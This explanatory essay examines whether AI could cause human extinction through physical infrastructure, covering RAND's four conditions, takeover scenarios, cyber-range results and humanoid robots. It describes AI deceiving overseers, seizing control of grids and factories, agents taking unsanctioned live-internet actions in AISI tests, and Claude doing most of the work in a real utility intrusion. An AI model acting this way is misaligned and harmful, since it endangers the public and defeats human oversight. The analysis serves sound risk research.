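# Could AI threaten humanity's existence through physical infrastructure, without people to maintain it?

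## The argument and where it comes from

Human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothesised outcome in which AI systems cause, or help to cause, the death of every human. In 2023 the three most cited researchers in the field and the heads of its biggest companies signed a one-sentence statement that listed this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. ControlAI's campaign page, *Extinction from AI*, reprints the text. The statement doesn't specify how AI could cause extinction, and much of the later dispute is about what an AI would have to do and what equipment it would need.

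AI systems run on computers, which need electricity, cooling, spare parts and people to keep all of these going. An AI that killed those people would seem to cut off its own supplies, perhaps before it had wiped out humanity. In May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, concluded in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that an AI could wipe out humanity only if it met four conditions, including the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

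### Terms

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived. Existential catastrophe is a wider category that includes both extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future. People could lose that control while remaining numerous and even prosperous. Sienicki and Sienicki also list a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors can never rebuild, and they warn against treating an argument for one of these outcomes as an argument for another. For example, a good argument that AI could wreck the world's institutions does not show that it could kill everyone.

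A takeover happens when AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs against people's will, whether or not anyone dies. A permanent takeover would be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived.

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. It need not be conscious or hostile. More resources, continued operation and greater freedom of action help with many tasks, so a system might seek them to achieve a quite different objective. Sienicki and Sienicki add that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that a capable AI will not necessarily seek power.

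A cyber-physical system is equipment in which software reads sensors and moves physical things. The glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, defines *cyber physical systems* as integrating computation with physical processes, so that both together determine how the system behaves. Examples include power grids, chemical plants and robots. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) describes robots as the arms and legs of a cyber-physical body. Another RAND report, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), also uses the term broadly. It describes a crisis exercise in which uncontrolled AI agents held robots and drones as well as the control systems for water and power supplies.

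### What RAND asked

Vermeer, a physical scientist, described the project in a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and all three began as sceptics. They also doubted that existing forecasts, which often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent, were much use for making policy. They tried to work out in detail how an AI could cause human extinction, and did not add a forecast of their own.

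They set out to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The reasoning behind the hypothesis was that humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for an AI to wipe out with any tool it might have. One sound counterexample would refute it, so it is reasonable to test it with a handful of cases. But the word "conclusively" makes it much harder to refute, because a scenario that looks possible but uncertain is not a counterexample, and most scenarios about future technology look like that.

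RAND asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, and left aside the separate question of whether it would try. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict extinction from superhuman AI, lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard it is to align an AI, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. RAND's question is a narrower version of the second, since an AI could overthrow humanity without killing everyone. It is also more practical to study, because researchers can count warheads, survivors and tonnes of gas but cannot yet observe what a future AI would want.

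### Three scenarios

The team picked three threats that people commonly regard as existential (nuclear war, pandemics and climate change) and asked how an AI might exploit each.

According to Vermeer, even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads held by nine countries, some people would most likely survive the blasts, the radioactive fallout and the nuclear winter (the long cooling under smoke from burning cities). People live in too many places to target them all directly, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The team also estimated that the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because less ash than the meteor produced could still be enough to wipe out humans.

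RAND also argued in its report that AI could not "at present" cause nuclear weapons to be used, because command systems have strict safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). RAND added that this might change if governments put AI models into the decision chain or if AI gained unauthorised access. Failing safeguards would make a nuclear war started by AI more likely, but would not by themselves change the estimate of who would survive it.

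Others rate the danger of nuclear war differently. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that in October 2026 a Lancet commission on global threats to health classed both nuclear war and malicious use of AI as threats with "extinction potential" this century. The two views differ partly in wording, since the Lancet's editorial called the likelihood of both dangers low, and Vermeer wrote only that a nuclear war would "probably" not kill every human being. But the commission also stressed that famine would reach regions far from the fighting. This matters for RAND's case because living far from any target protects people less from a failed harvest than from the blast.

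A pandemic that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would spare one person in 10,000, or more than 800,000 people. Vermeer puts the minimal population from which the species could eventually recover at a few thousand. If that minimum were 3,000, an attacker would have to cut the number of survivors by a further factor of more than 250, to about one person in 2.7 million. Each additional reduction is also likely to be harder than the one before, since the remaining survivors would be the hardest to reach.

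The team nonetheless judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat. It thought that deliberate design could probably bring lethality close to 100 percent, and that an AI could help the result spread fast and widely. The main obstacle is that communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to infect or kill them in some other way. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, a news article that quotes the report at length, the team could not determine whether the scenario is a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out. The Los Angeles Times adds that the team pictured humans, rather than an autonomous AI, overseeing and carrying out such an attack.

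The third scenario is malicious geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to do harm. Ordinary climate change would not be enough to cause extinction, even if an AI accelerated it, because people would move to wherever they could still live, including the poles. But industry can produce much more potent greenhouse gases at scale, and these persist in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. RAND estimates that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic the world produces in a year, would leave humans no habitable place on Earth.

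Of the scenarios, geoengineering comes closest to disproving the hypothesis. RAND's report, as quoted by The Sociable, calls it "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but also says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it. The physical danger looks real on RAND's own numbers, but AI's contribution to it is doubtful. A human organisation with the same factories and secrecy would pose the same danger.

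None of this settles the hypothesis. The nuclear case supports it, the pandemic case is undecided, and the geoengineering case would refute it if someone could show the AI's part in the plan. These verdicts treat each method separately, but the report concedes that a capable adversary might combine them, in which case no single method would have to kill everyone. It also concedes that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so even a viable number of survivors might not last. Both points make the figure of 800,000 survivors less reassuring, particularly since they would be one in ten thousand of today's population, scattered over the whole planet.

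### Four conditions

From these cases the team drew a list of what an AI would need:

1. an objective to cause human extinction;
2. control over the key cyber-physical systems that create the threat;
3. independence from human maintainers, so that it keeps running when nobody is left to look after it;
4. enough skill at persuasion or deception that people help it and do not notice the plan in time.

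The requirement for an objective follows from the difficulty of the task. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, and that each would be immensely hard to carry out. An actor has to want the outcome and keep working towards it through many obstacles. Although the team had set aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone, the report stipulates this motive as a requirement, without estimating how likely it is. Sienicki and Sienicki would resist reading the requirement too literally. They argue that catastrophic behaviour does not imply malevolent intention, because badly specified objectives, unexpected generalisation and human misuse can all produce it. An AI might pursue extinction as a means to something else, or a person might supply the objective and use the AI as a tool. RAND's scenarios fit equally well with this broader reading, in which the AI or its user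 has an aim that leads to extinction.

Control over physical systems is the most obvious of the four, because software can't launch missiles or manufacture gas by itself. The Sociable reports that in the pandemic scenario, the AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to do the manual work.

The AI would need to persuade and deceive people because the preparations would take a long time and many people could interrupt them. For instance, chemical production on the required scale would have to escape international monitoring, and the plant workers would have to be willing or misled.

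The pandemic scenario best shows the reasoning behind the maintainer condition. If the disease worked as planned, the workers who run power stations, repair cooling equipment and deliver fuel would fall ill or die along with everyone else, and society would start to collapse. According to the report, "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on for functionality would almost certainly shut down". But some communities would have isolated themselves and survived. Causing extinction would require further action against them, which an AI could not take once its computers had stopped. The plan would therefore fail unless the AI could keep running without people. A system that could run and copy itself indefinitely after every human had died would fully satisfy the condition. A less durable system might be enough if it lasted until it had killed the survivors.

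*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences in opinion about AI risk, also records this reasoning among the optimistic arguments, though from only one speaker. The speaker's version relies on a prediction that AI will become superintelligent before it becomes robust, meaning able to sustain and reproduce itself without human infrastructure. If a superintelligent AI that was not yet robust brought down civilisation, it would die out and some humans would survive. RAND makes no such prediction, and Vermeer calls it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

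The condition that an AI be able to survive without human maintainers may not apply to every scenario. According to The Sociable, the report says an AI would need at least three things for geoengineering: the ability to orchestrate large-scale chemical manufacturing, the ability to hide its intent and actions, and the objective. Survival without maintainers is on the corresponding list for pathogens but not on this one. A plausible reason is that a disease can burn out or be contained by quarantine, whereas a gas that persists for centuries keeps heating the planet whether or not any computer is still running. The AI would still need to survive without maintainers if society broke down before enough gas had been produced, because it would then have to finish production alone. The four conditions therefore seem to be pooled from separate scenarios, which do not strictly support the claim that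 an AI needs all four in every case.

### The logical form

Vermeer states the claim plainly: an AI that lacked any one of the four capabilities would fail. Write $E$ for extinction through an AI's plan, and $O$, $C$, $M$ and $D$ for the objective, the control of physical systems, the independence from maintainers and the power to persuade or deceive. The argument then asserts

$$E \Rightarrow O \land C \land M \land D.$$

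Each condition is necessary, so the absence of one is enough to defeat the plan. The implication does not run backwards. An AI with all four might still fail, because a pathogen might not spread as intended or a remote community might hold out. For probabilities the same structure gives a ceiling:

$$P(E) \le \min\{P(O),\, P(C),\, P(M),\, P(D)\}.$$

The chance of extinction by this route cannot exceed the chance of the least likely condition, however the conditions depend on one another. Someone who believes an AI has only a 1 percent chance of ever running without maintainers must therefore put the chance of extinction by this route at 1 percent or less. This limit applies only if the condition is necessary, so if there is even one way around a condition, it no longer belongs on the list.

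It also matters what $E$ leaves out. Sienicki and Sienicki split the probability of an existential outcome, $X$, into two parts. With $K$ for a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation in which AI plays a part, and $Q$ for the chance of avoiding every existential outcome once $K$ has occurred,

$$P(X) = P(K)\,(1-Q) + P(X \cap \lnot K).$$

RAND's scenarios cover only one part of the first term, the outcome in which everyone dies. The second term covers existential outcomes that occur without any such catastrophe, for example a gradual and permanent transfer of decisions to machines. The four conditions set no upper limit on the second term.

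This is probably why other lists of requirements look different. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence, but say that a path to catastrophe need not involve all of them, since a system with little autonomy could still assist a harmful user. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what AI would need before humanity could lose control of it: much better long-term planning, concealment of its actions, evasion of oversight, access to real-world systems and resistance to shutdown. Concealment and access closely match two of RAND's conditions. The Axios list doesn't require AI to aim for extinction or to do without human maintainers, which makes sense, because an AI in control of living people could have them do the maintenance.

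Vermeer's policy advice follows at least partly from the argument. He wants fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent warming gases and better pandemic surveillance, which would make the physical means harder to obtain or less deadly, whoever tried to use them. He also supports investment in AI safety research. He rejects shutting down AI development because people value its benefits and, he argues, should not give them up to avoid a potential but highly uncertain catastrophe. This last position depends on how he weighs those benefits against the risk, and the four conditions do not entail it.

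### Why only three methods?

The Existential Risk Observatory objected soon after publication that an advanced AI would not be limited to nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering. In its view, the RAND team had in effect tried to predict the plan of something far more intelligent than themselves. Even if those three methods failed, the AI might succeed with one that humans don't know about. The Observatory also argued that an AI could first take control, which would require comparatively few deaths, and then cause extinction by any means and at any pace.

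There are good reasons for RAND's choice. Testing the claim that nobody can describe a convincing scenario requires describing some, and these three at least rest on known quantities that a critic can check, unlike "It would think of something". Even people who take the danger seriously find the details hard to supply. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic because he thought that it and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly, wrote in September 2026 that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey, according to the Los Angeles Times. A better reason for RAND's choice is that most of the obstacles it found come from the target rather than the weapon. Humans are numerous, scattered and quick to isolate themselves when frightened, and an unfamiliar method would have to overcome that too. It would also still need machinery or human hands to act in the physical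 world.

Three worked cases, however, cannot establish that all methods share the same four requirements, and the maintainer condition is the most vulnerable to a new method. RAND derives that condition from the need to pursue survivors. A weapon that killed everyone at once would leave no survivors to pursue, and an AI that wanted only extinction could then shut down. Vermeer mentions that some people expect a superintelligence to use novel technology such as nanotechnology this way, but his team did not analyse it, and no one has shown that such a weapon is possible. The maintainer condition is therefore best read as a claim about attacks that leave survivors, including RAND's nuclear and pandemic cases.

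## How an AI could come to control power grids, factories and other physical systems

An AI could meet RAND's second condition, control over the key physical systems, in three ways. The owners could give it authority over the machinery, it could break in, or it could give advice that people carry out. Much of the public evidence concerns break-ins, though a break-in is probably the least useful of the three for a plan that takes years.

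### The control loop

An industrial control system consists of the computers and networks that run machinery in plants, grids and pipelines. Operational technology (OT) is a broader term for any programmable equipment that senses or changes the physical world, including fire control and building management systems.

In a town's water system, for example, a pump fills a tank and a sensor measures the water level. A controller, which is a small, rugged computer, compares the reading with two limits set by an engineer. It starts the pump when the water falls below 2 metres and stops it when the water reaches 4 metres. The pump is the actuator, the part that moves something. An operator watches the level on a screen and can change the limits or work the pump by hand. This control loop runs continuously, even when the operator isn't watching.

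Write $h$ for the water level, $A$ for the tank's floor area, $q_{in}$ for the pump's flow and $q_{out}$ for the town's use. Let $u$ equal 1 when the pump is running and 0 when it is off. Then

$$A\,\frac{dh}{dt} = u\,q_{in} - q_{out}.$$

The controller chooses $u$ from the measured level, which may differ from the real one. Suppose the tank's floor area is 20 square metres, the pump delivers 30 cubic metres an hour and the town uses 10. The water then rises by a metre an hour while the pump runs. If the sensor sticks at 3 metres during filling, the controller never receives the reading that would stop the pump, and a tank 5 metres deep starts to overflow two hours later. If the operator's screen uses the same sensor, it shows 3 metres throughout. An AI could therefore control the pump without controlling the whole loop. Falsifying a reading, changing a limit or giving the operator bad advice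 could each be enough.

A large chemical works has many such loops. Engineers use a scheme called the Purdue Model to sort the equipment into levels, from the machinery at the bottom to the office computers at the top. The table applies the model to the waterworks and adds the uses of AI listed in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the American agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, is one of nine agencies from seven countries that wrote the guidance.

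| Level | At the waterworks | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | level sensor, pump | supply data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | the computer that starts and stops the pump | small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | the operator's screen | models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator |
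| 3: site-wide supervision | records for the whole site | forecasts of maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | planning, purchasing, billing | language models and AI agents that improve business processes |

### Authority from the owners

Infrastructure owners have used statistical models and machine learning in their engineering for many years. According to CISA, the AI at levels 0 to 3 is typically a predictive model trained for one job. Large language models (the technology behind chatbots) typically work at the business levels, sometimes on data exported from the plant. So the general-purpose systems in most extinction scenarios are usually the furthest from the physical equipment. However, the agencies' list mixes established uses with potential ones and gives little indication of how common each is.

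CISA and its partners advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. They think language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions, because they can produce plausible but false answers. They prefer that the plant send data out to the AI without giving it a standing connection back in. They also say that any process using AI should be able to revert to ordinary automation or manual operation, and that owners should decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before that happens.

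All of this is voluntary, and the agencies describe a trend that could weaken it. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, and the agencies expect increasingly sophisticated devices whose AI can help engineer and modify the control itself. An owner could therefore bring AI close to the actuators just by replacing a worn-out part. CISA advises owners to demand details from the vendor and keep the ability to switch the AI features off.

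Authority would matter most in nuclear command, and governments have been reluctant to grant it to AI. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was a statement of intent by two of the nine nuclear states, and no inspections verify it. Governments could also relax the safeguards that RAND relies on.

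Governments might let AI make nuclear launch decisions because it can respond faster than people. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated an American missile launch, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A shorter warning time leaves less time for such judgement. A government that fears a surprise attack has a reason to automate its response, and a stronger one if it suspects its rivals of doing the same, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. An AI with no authority to launch could still be dangerous, because people might act on a false warning from it.

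### Breaking in

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well AI can attack computer networks. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two of these ranges. The Last Ones imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system and has 7 steps.

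Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the company Anthropic, was the first to finish The Last Ones. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. It failed to finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the parts that imitate ordinary office computing, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a similar pattern for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished both ranges, as AISI announced in May in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

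| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| GPT-5.5, earlier result | 2 of 10 | not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, result reported in May | 3 of 10 | no completion reported |

With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. The Cooling Tower result still matters because even one success shows that a model can complete the task.

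These figures probably understate what the models could do with more computing. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and the results were still improving at the cap. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress* compared seven earlier models and found that performance rose with the logarithm of the computing spent, with no sign of levelling off. If $s$ is the number of steps completed and $c$ the computing, this means roughly

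$$s \approx a + b\log_{10} c,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model. Each tenfold increase in spending buys about the same number of extra steps, so a patient attacker gets further but pays steeply for it. Newer models also get further on the same budget. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly sixfold a year, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat that trend.

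In other respects, attacking the ranges is easier than attacking real systems. The models start each attack with access to the network. The networks are small and undefended, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

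More recent models have narrowed this uncertainty a little. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation, also found a meaningful risk to real systems, but the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It scored 52 percent on evasion, barely above the 51 percent of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If evasion is improving more slowly than the ability to find flaws, active defenders, whom AISI's ranges leave out, would remain a serious obstacle.

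In January 2026 an unknown person or group used Anthropic's Claude to break into the office network of a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area of Mexico. Claude did most of the technical work. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker had not previously aimed to reach industrial equipment, but Claude identified a server connecting the office network to the control systems as a valuable target and tried to break into it. The attempt failed, and Dragos saw no further evidence that the attacker had reached the control systems.

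Dragos adds that it has not found AI autonomously compromising and disrupting infrastructure in the real attacks it has investigated. This finding is more credible because the company sells security for industrial systems and would gain from alarm. It also found that current models contribute no new techniques for attacking industrial equipment, but do make the equipment easier to find for someone already inside the office network.

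In the Mexican case a human chose to attack, but agents have also gone after real targets without being told to. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, agents in 10 of 122 test runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI has identified no resulting harm. OpenAI has confirmed that two of the 19 actions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI groups the episode with other recent incidents reported by OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that harm can come from capable agents exceeding their authority during research as well as from deliberate misuse. The four behaviours AISI considered most significant involved people, software and other AI agents, not industrial machinery. Investigators did not find that an AI had reached physical equipment in either the Mexican intrusion or AISI's tests.

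### Acting on an AI's advice

An AI can affect machinery it doesn't control through the people who rely on its predictions. CISA and its partners give the fictional example of a company that wants an AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. In their advice on monitoring such a system, the AI can read the plant's data but can't change anything. Maintenance staff decide what to do with its predictions. If they believed a false warning, they would take a healthy generator out of service, and if the AI missed a real fault, the generator might break.

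Having a person oversee an AI therefore helps only as far as that person can check its output. The agencies worry that operators will misread the output, tire of false alarms or miss a danger because the AI missed it. They recommend training staff to compare the output with other evidence, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors and their own senses. At the waterworks, for example, someone could look into the tank.

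AI advice at the business levels may matter more for extinction. Managers decide what a factory makes and how much of it, and an AI that drafts their production plans could change the output without access to a controller. This seems the most natural route for RAND's greenhouse-gas scenario, since the plants would be running normally to fill what appeared to be ordinary orders, and no alarm would sound on the factory floor. The AI would have to get its plans past the people who approve budgets, buy raw materials and inspect the plant.

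### From access to control

People at a plant can usually stop a machine by hand, and CISA insists on manual fallback to preserve that ability. This only works if staff notice the trouble in time and still know how to run the equipment themselves. The agencies expect heavy reliance on AI to erode those skills. They also warn that where AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. The waterworks had two hours before its tank overflowed, but a disturbance on a power grid can spread in seconds. Owners can maintain these skills through regular practice, but automation saves money partly by reducing the number of skilled staff they need.

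Independent safety systems work even if no one notices a fault. The waterworks could fit a float switch that cuts the pump's power at 4.5 metres regardless of the controller, so a false reading couldn't make the tank overflow. But the switch wouldn't help if the false reading were too high. The controller would then leave the pump off, and the town would drain a full 4 metres of water in eight hours. CISA and its partners also list bypassed safety measures among the risks of manipulated AI, so owners can't assume that every safeguard will stay independent. And safety systems exist to keep a plant within its design limits, so they wouldn't stop a factory that makes a dangerous gas efficiently and without leaks.

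Industrial sites also differ from one another. Many have old equipment, proprietary data formats and one-off solutions that only their own operators understand. CISA says this makes it harder for owners to install AI. It also hinders intruders, because skill gained at one plant may be useless at the next. AI weakened this defence in the Mexican case. The attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems, but Claude supplied it, recognising the relevant server within hours. Copies of a capable model could also study many plants at once. But recognising a system is much easier than operating it, and much of what an intruder would need to know may never have been written down.

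The gap between disrupting a system and running it is, I think, the most important of these obstacles for RAND's argument.

A Russian military cyberattack on Ukraine's grid in 2015 cut off power to more than 200,000 people, but only for several hours. An attacker can black out a region by causing one well-placed failure, but running a grid requires matching supply to demand at every moment, obtaining fuel and repairing whatever breaks, all while the owners try to take the system back. An AI with nobody on site couldn't free a jammed valve, so it would need helpers or robots. RAND warns that a software update may one day be enough to put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control.

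How much this gap matters depends on the method of killing. A nuclear launch requires only a moment's control, though of some of the world's best-guarded systems, while the greenhouse-gas plan requires control of factories for years. On RAND's estimate of the quantity needed, an industry with a tenth of the plastics industry's output by weight could take up to a decade to make the gas. An intruder is unlikely to keep control of that many factories for that long against their owners' will. The AI would need the owners to grant it authority or follow its advice, and success on a cyber range is weak evidence that it could get them to do either.

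Whether owners will grant that authority is therefore a central question. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that they will do so slowly in safety-critical work, because organisations and institutions change at a human pace and a system must be shown to work before people will rely on it. CISA's guidance offers considerable support for this view. Older equipment often lacks the standardised data and computing that AI needs, and AI may be too slow for the strict timing of a control loop or fail to meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires. International technical standards for AI are mostly written for office computing.

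Commercial pressure pushes the other way. The company in the generator example hopes to cut downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent, and competitors would find it hard to forgo such savings. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, describes a race between nations to adopt AI across their economies. It cites a Deloitte survey in which almost a quarter of companies reported at least moderate use of AI agents, while only one in five had mature arrangements for governing them. The survey covered only companies that already use AI, so it overstates overall adoption and is weak evidence about power stations. But it suggests that many companies adopt agents before they are ready to supervise them.

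Jackson doubts that adopting AI quickly will always be an advantage. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little slack for catching errors. Adding fast and unpredictable agents to such systems should produce more accidents, and Jackson expects companies and countries that manage these risks well to overtake some that adopted AI sooner. A run of damaging failures might lead owners to take authority back from AI before it had enough to be dangerous. But if such failures became routine, operators would find it harder to tell an AI's early attempts to take control from ordinary faults.

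## Whether robots could do the physical work people do

In RAND's argument, robots would give an AI the physical reach it needs to operate machinery without human helpers, and they could also replace the people who maintain its computers and power supply. Replacing those people is much harder. A hijacked truck only has to drive to ram a substation, but a maintenance robot would have to repair the substation afterwards, find out what else is broken, and keep doing that kind of work for years.

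A general-purpose robot could do most manual tasks that a person can, rather than one task in one place. No robot on sale fits that description. The closest candidates are humanoid robots, which have a human-like torso, arms and hands, on legs or wheels, so that they can work in places built for people.

### One software update away

RAND's *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* is mostly about how many robots an attacker could control at once. Vermeer and colleagues fear that a software update could give an adversary control of millions of robots that people had bought for ordinary work. The danger comes from flaws that many robots share, because an attacker who found one in a whole product line could send new instructions to every unit. If the robots also ran artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, they could carry out a broad order without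 further guidance.

The paper includes a table of possible threats, which reads in outline:

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | stalking, extortion | isolated assaults | one mass-casualty attack | none listed |
| Organised group | threats against rival groups | a series of assaults | a terror campaign | several mass-casualty attacks |
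| Hostile state | threats against leaders, staff and their families | a continuing campaign | an insurgency | general warfare |

The table has no separate row for a misaligned AI, though the paper mentions one as a possible organiser of the worst attacks. General warfare is the most severe entry, and even that falls well short of extinction.

Their most detailed example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, vehicles and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks, while driverless cars block the highways and driverless locomotives block the railway. The attack directly endangers a million people and disrupts a third of the country's container shipping capacity. Repairs would require trained people, who might be scarce if robots had already taken over much of that work. The country might also be unwilling to use robots for the repairs, because the attack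 would destroy public trust in them. The example bears on the maintainer condition because each maintenance job that robots take over reduces AI's dependence on people and makes people rely more on robots.

The "millions" of machines that Vermeer and colleagues counted are less alarming than they sound, at least for now, because they are autonomous mobile robots, self-driving vehicles and drones, which could do plenty of damage but very little maintenance. Humanoids are far fewer, but two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, supplied about three quarters of those shipped in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). An attacker who took over both companies' update systems could therefore reach most of the newest humanoids.

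### What the robots can do in late 2026

Counterpoint, a market research firm, estimates that more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in those six months and expects more than 50,000 for the whole year. That would be about three times the 16,000 installations in 2025 that the firm reported in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that the firm counted another 16,000 shipments in the third quarter, so about 12,000 more in the fourth would bring the year's total to 50,000.

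Other counts differ, probably because analysts disagree about what qualifies as a humanoid. For 2025, Fortune (2026) cites just over 13,000 and IDC (2026) gives more than 18,000. For the first half of 2026, WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives 19,100. Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) cites a Chinese industry report that claims more than 40,000 for the same period from China alone.

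Few of these machines do manual work. In Counterpoint's count, over 60 percent went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Another 13 percent went to factories and 5 percent to warehouses, about 4,000 robots in total. A Counterpoint analyst quoted by IT之家 describes these deployments as still at the proof-of-concept stage. WAM reports more than 70 percent in "industrial and commercial" use, but that category might include rented performers and shop guides.

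The best factory results are for one simple task repeated many times. In March 2026 a humanoid made by Xiaomi spent three hours feeding special nuts to a car production line and succeeded in 90.2 percent of its attempts. Four months later the company claimed 98 percent, compared with about 99 percent for people. The robot would still fail nearly eight times in an eight-hour shift, twice as often as a person, according to Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026). Xiaomi hasn't disclosed how often people had to step in or how often the robot needed servicing, which would matter more than the success rate for an AI without maintainers.

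A Chinese bearing factory, where about a dozen robots made by Leju load parts, provides a little more information about endurance. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that after a year the robots had run for about 1,000 hours and handled more than 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98 percent. They take 35 to 40 seconds a part, or roughly 600 to 700 hours for 60,000 parts, so the 1,000 hours is probably the total for the whole group. Each robot would then have worked for less than 100 hours in a year, or about two weeks of full-time work. The robots are also slower than a skilled worker, who loads a part in about 15 seconds. UBTech, another Chinese maker, says its Walker S2 is 30 to 50 percent as productive as a human worker. Jacobs's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* adds that a person has to change the robot's hands for different tasks and that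 its joints need to become more durable.

All of these figures come from companies with an interest in the result. A slightly more independent test began in September 2025, when the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 manual tasks, most of them easy for an eight-year-old. Three and a half months later, the robotics startup Physical Intelligence announced that its robot had done 10 of them, in trials the company ran itself. According to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), the robot succeeded 52 percent of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task. In January 2026 Holson set harder tasks, including hammering a nail and making a bed. More than seven months later, the newsletter knew of no announced solution to any of them.

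Maintenance would be harder still. Holson's long tasks take about five minutes, whereas rebuilding an engine takes hours, and Physical Intelligence's latest model can keep at most 15 minutes of what it has done in memory. Robots also handle new situations badly. Galbot, whose robots fetch boxes in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse, had to retrain them for each new product. Maintenance robots couldn't be trained in advance for every fault, because machines often break in ways that nobody has seen before.

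### Minds or bodies?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about why humanoid robots aren't more useful. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, suspects that robots are limited more by their minds than by their bodies. Lee, the journalist behind Understanding AI, thinks that hands, durability and the cost of repairs are the harder problem. A better model could make thousands of existing robots useful within days if Cotra is right, but if Lee is right, someone first has to design better machines and then build them in large numbers.

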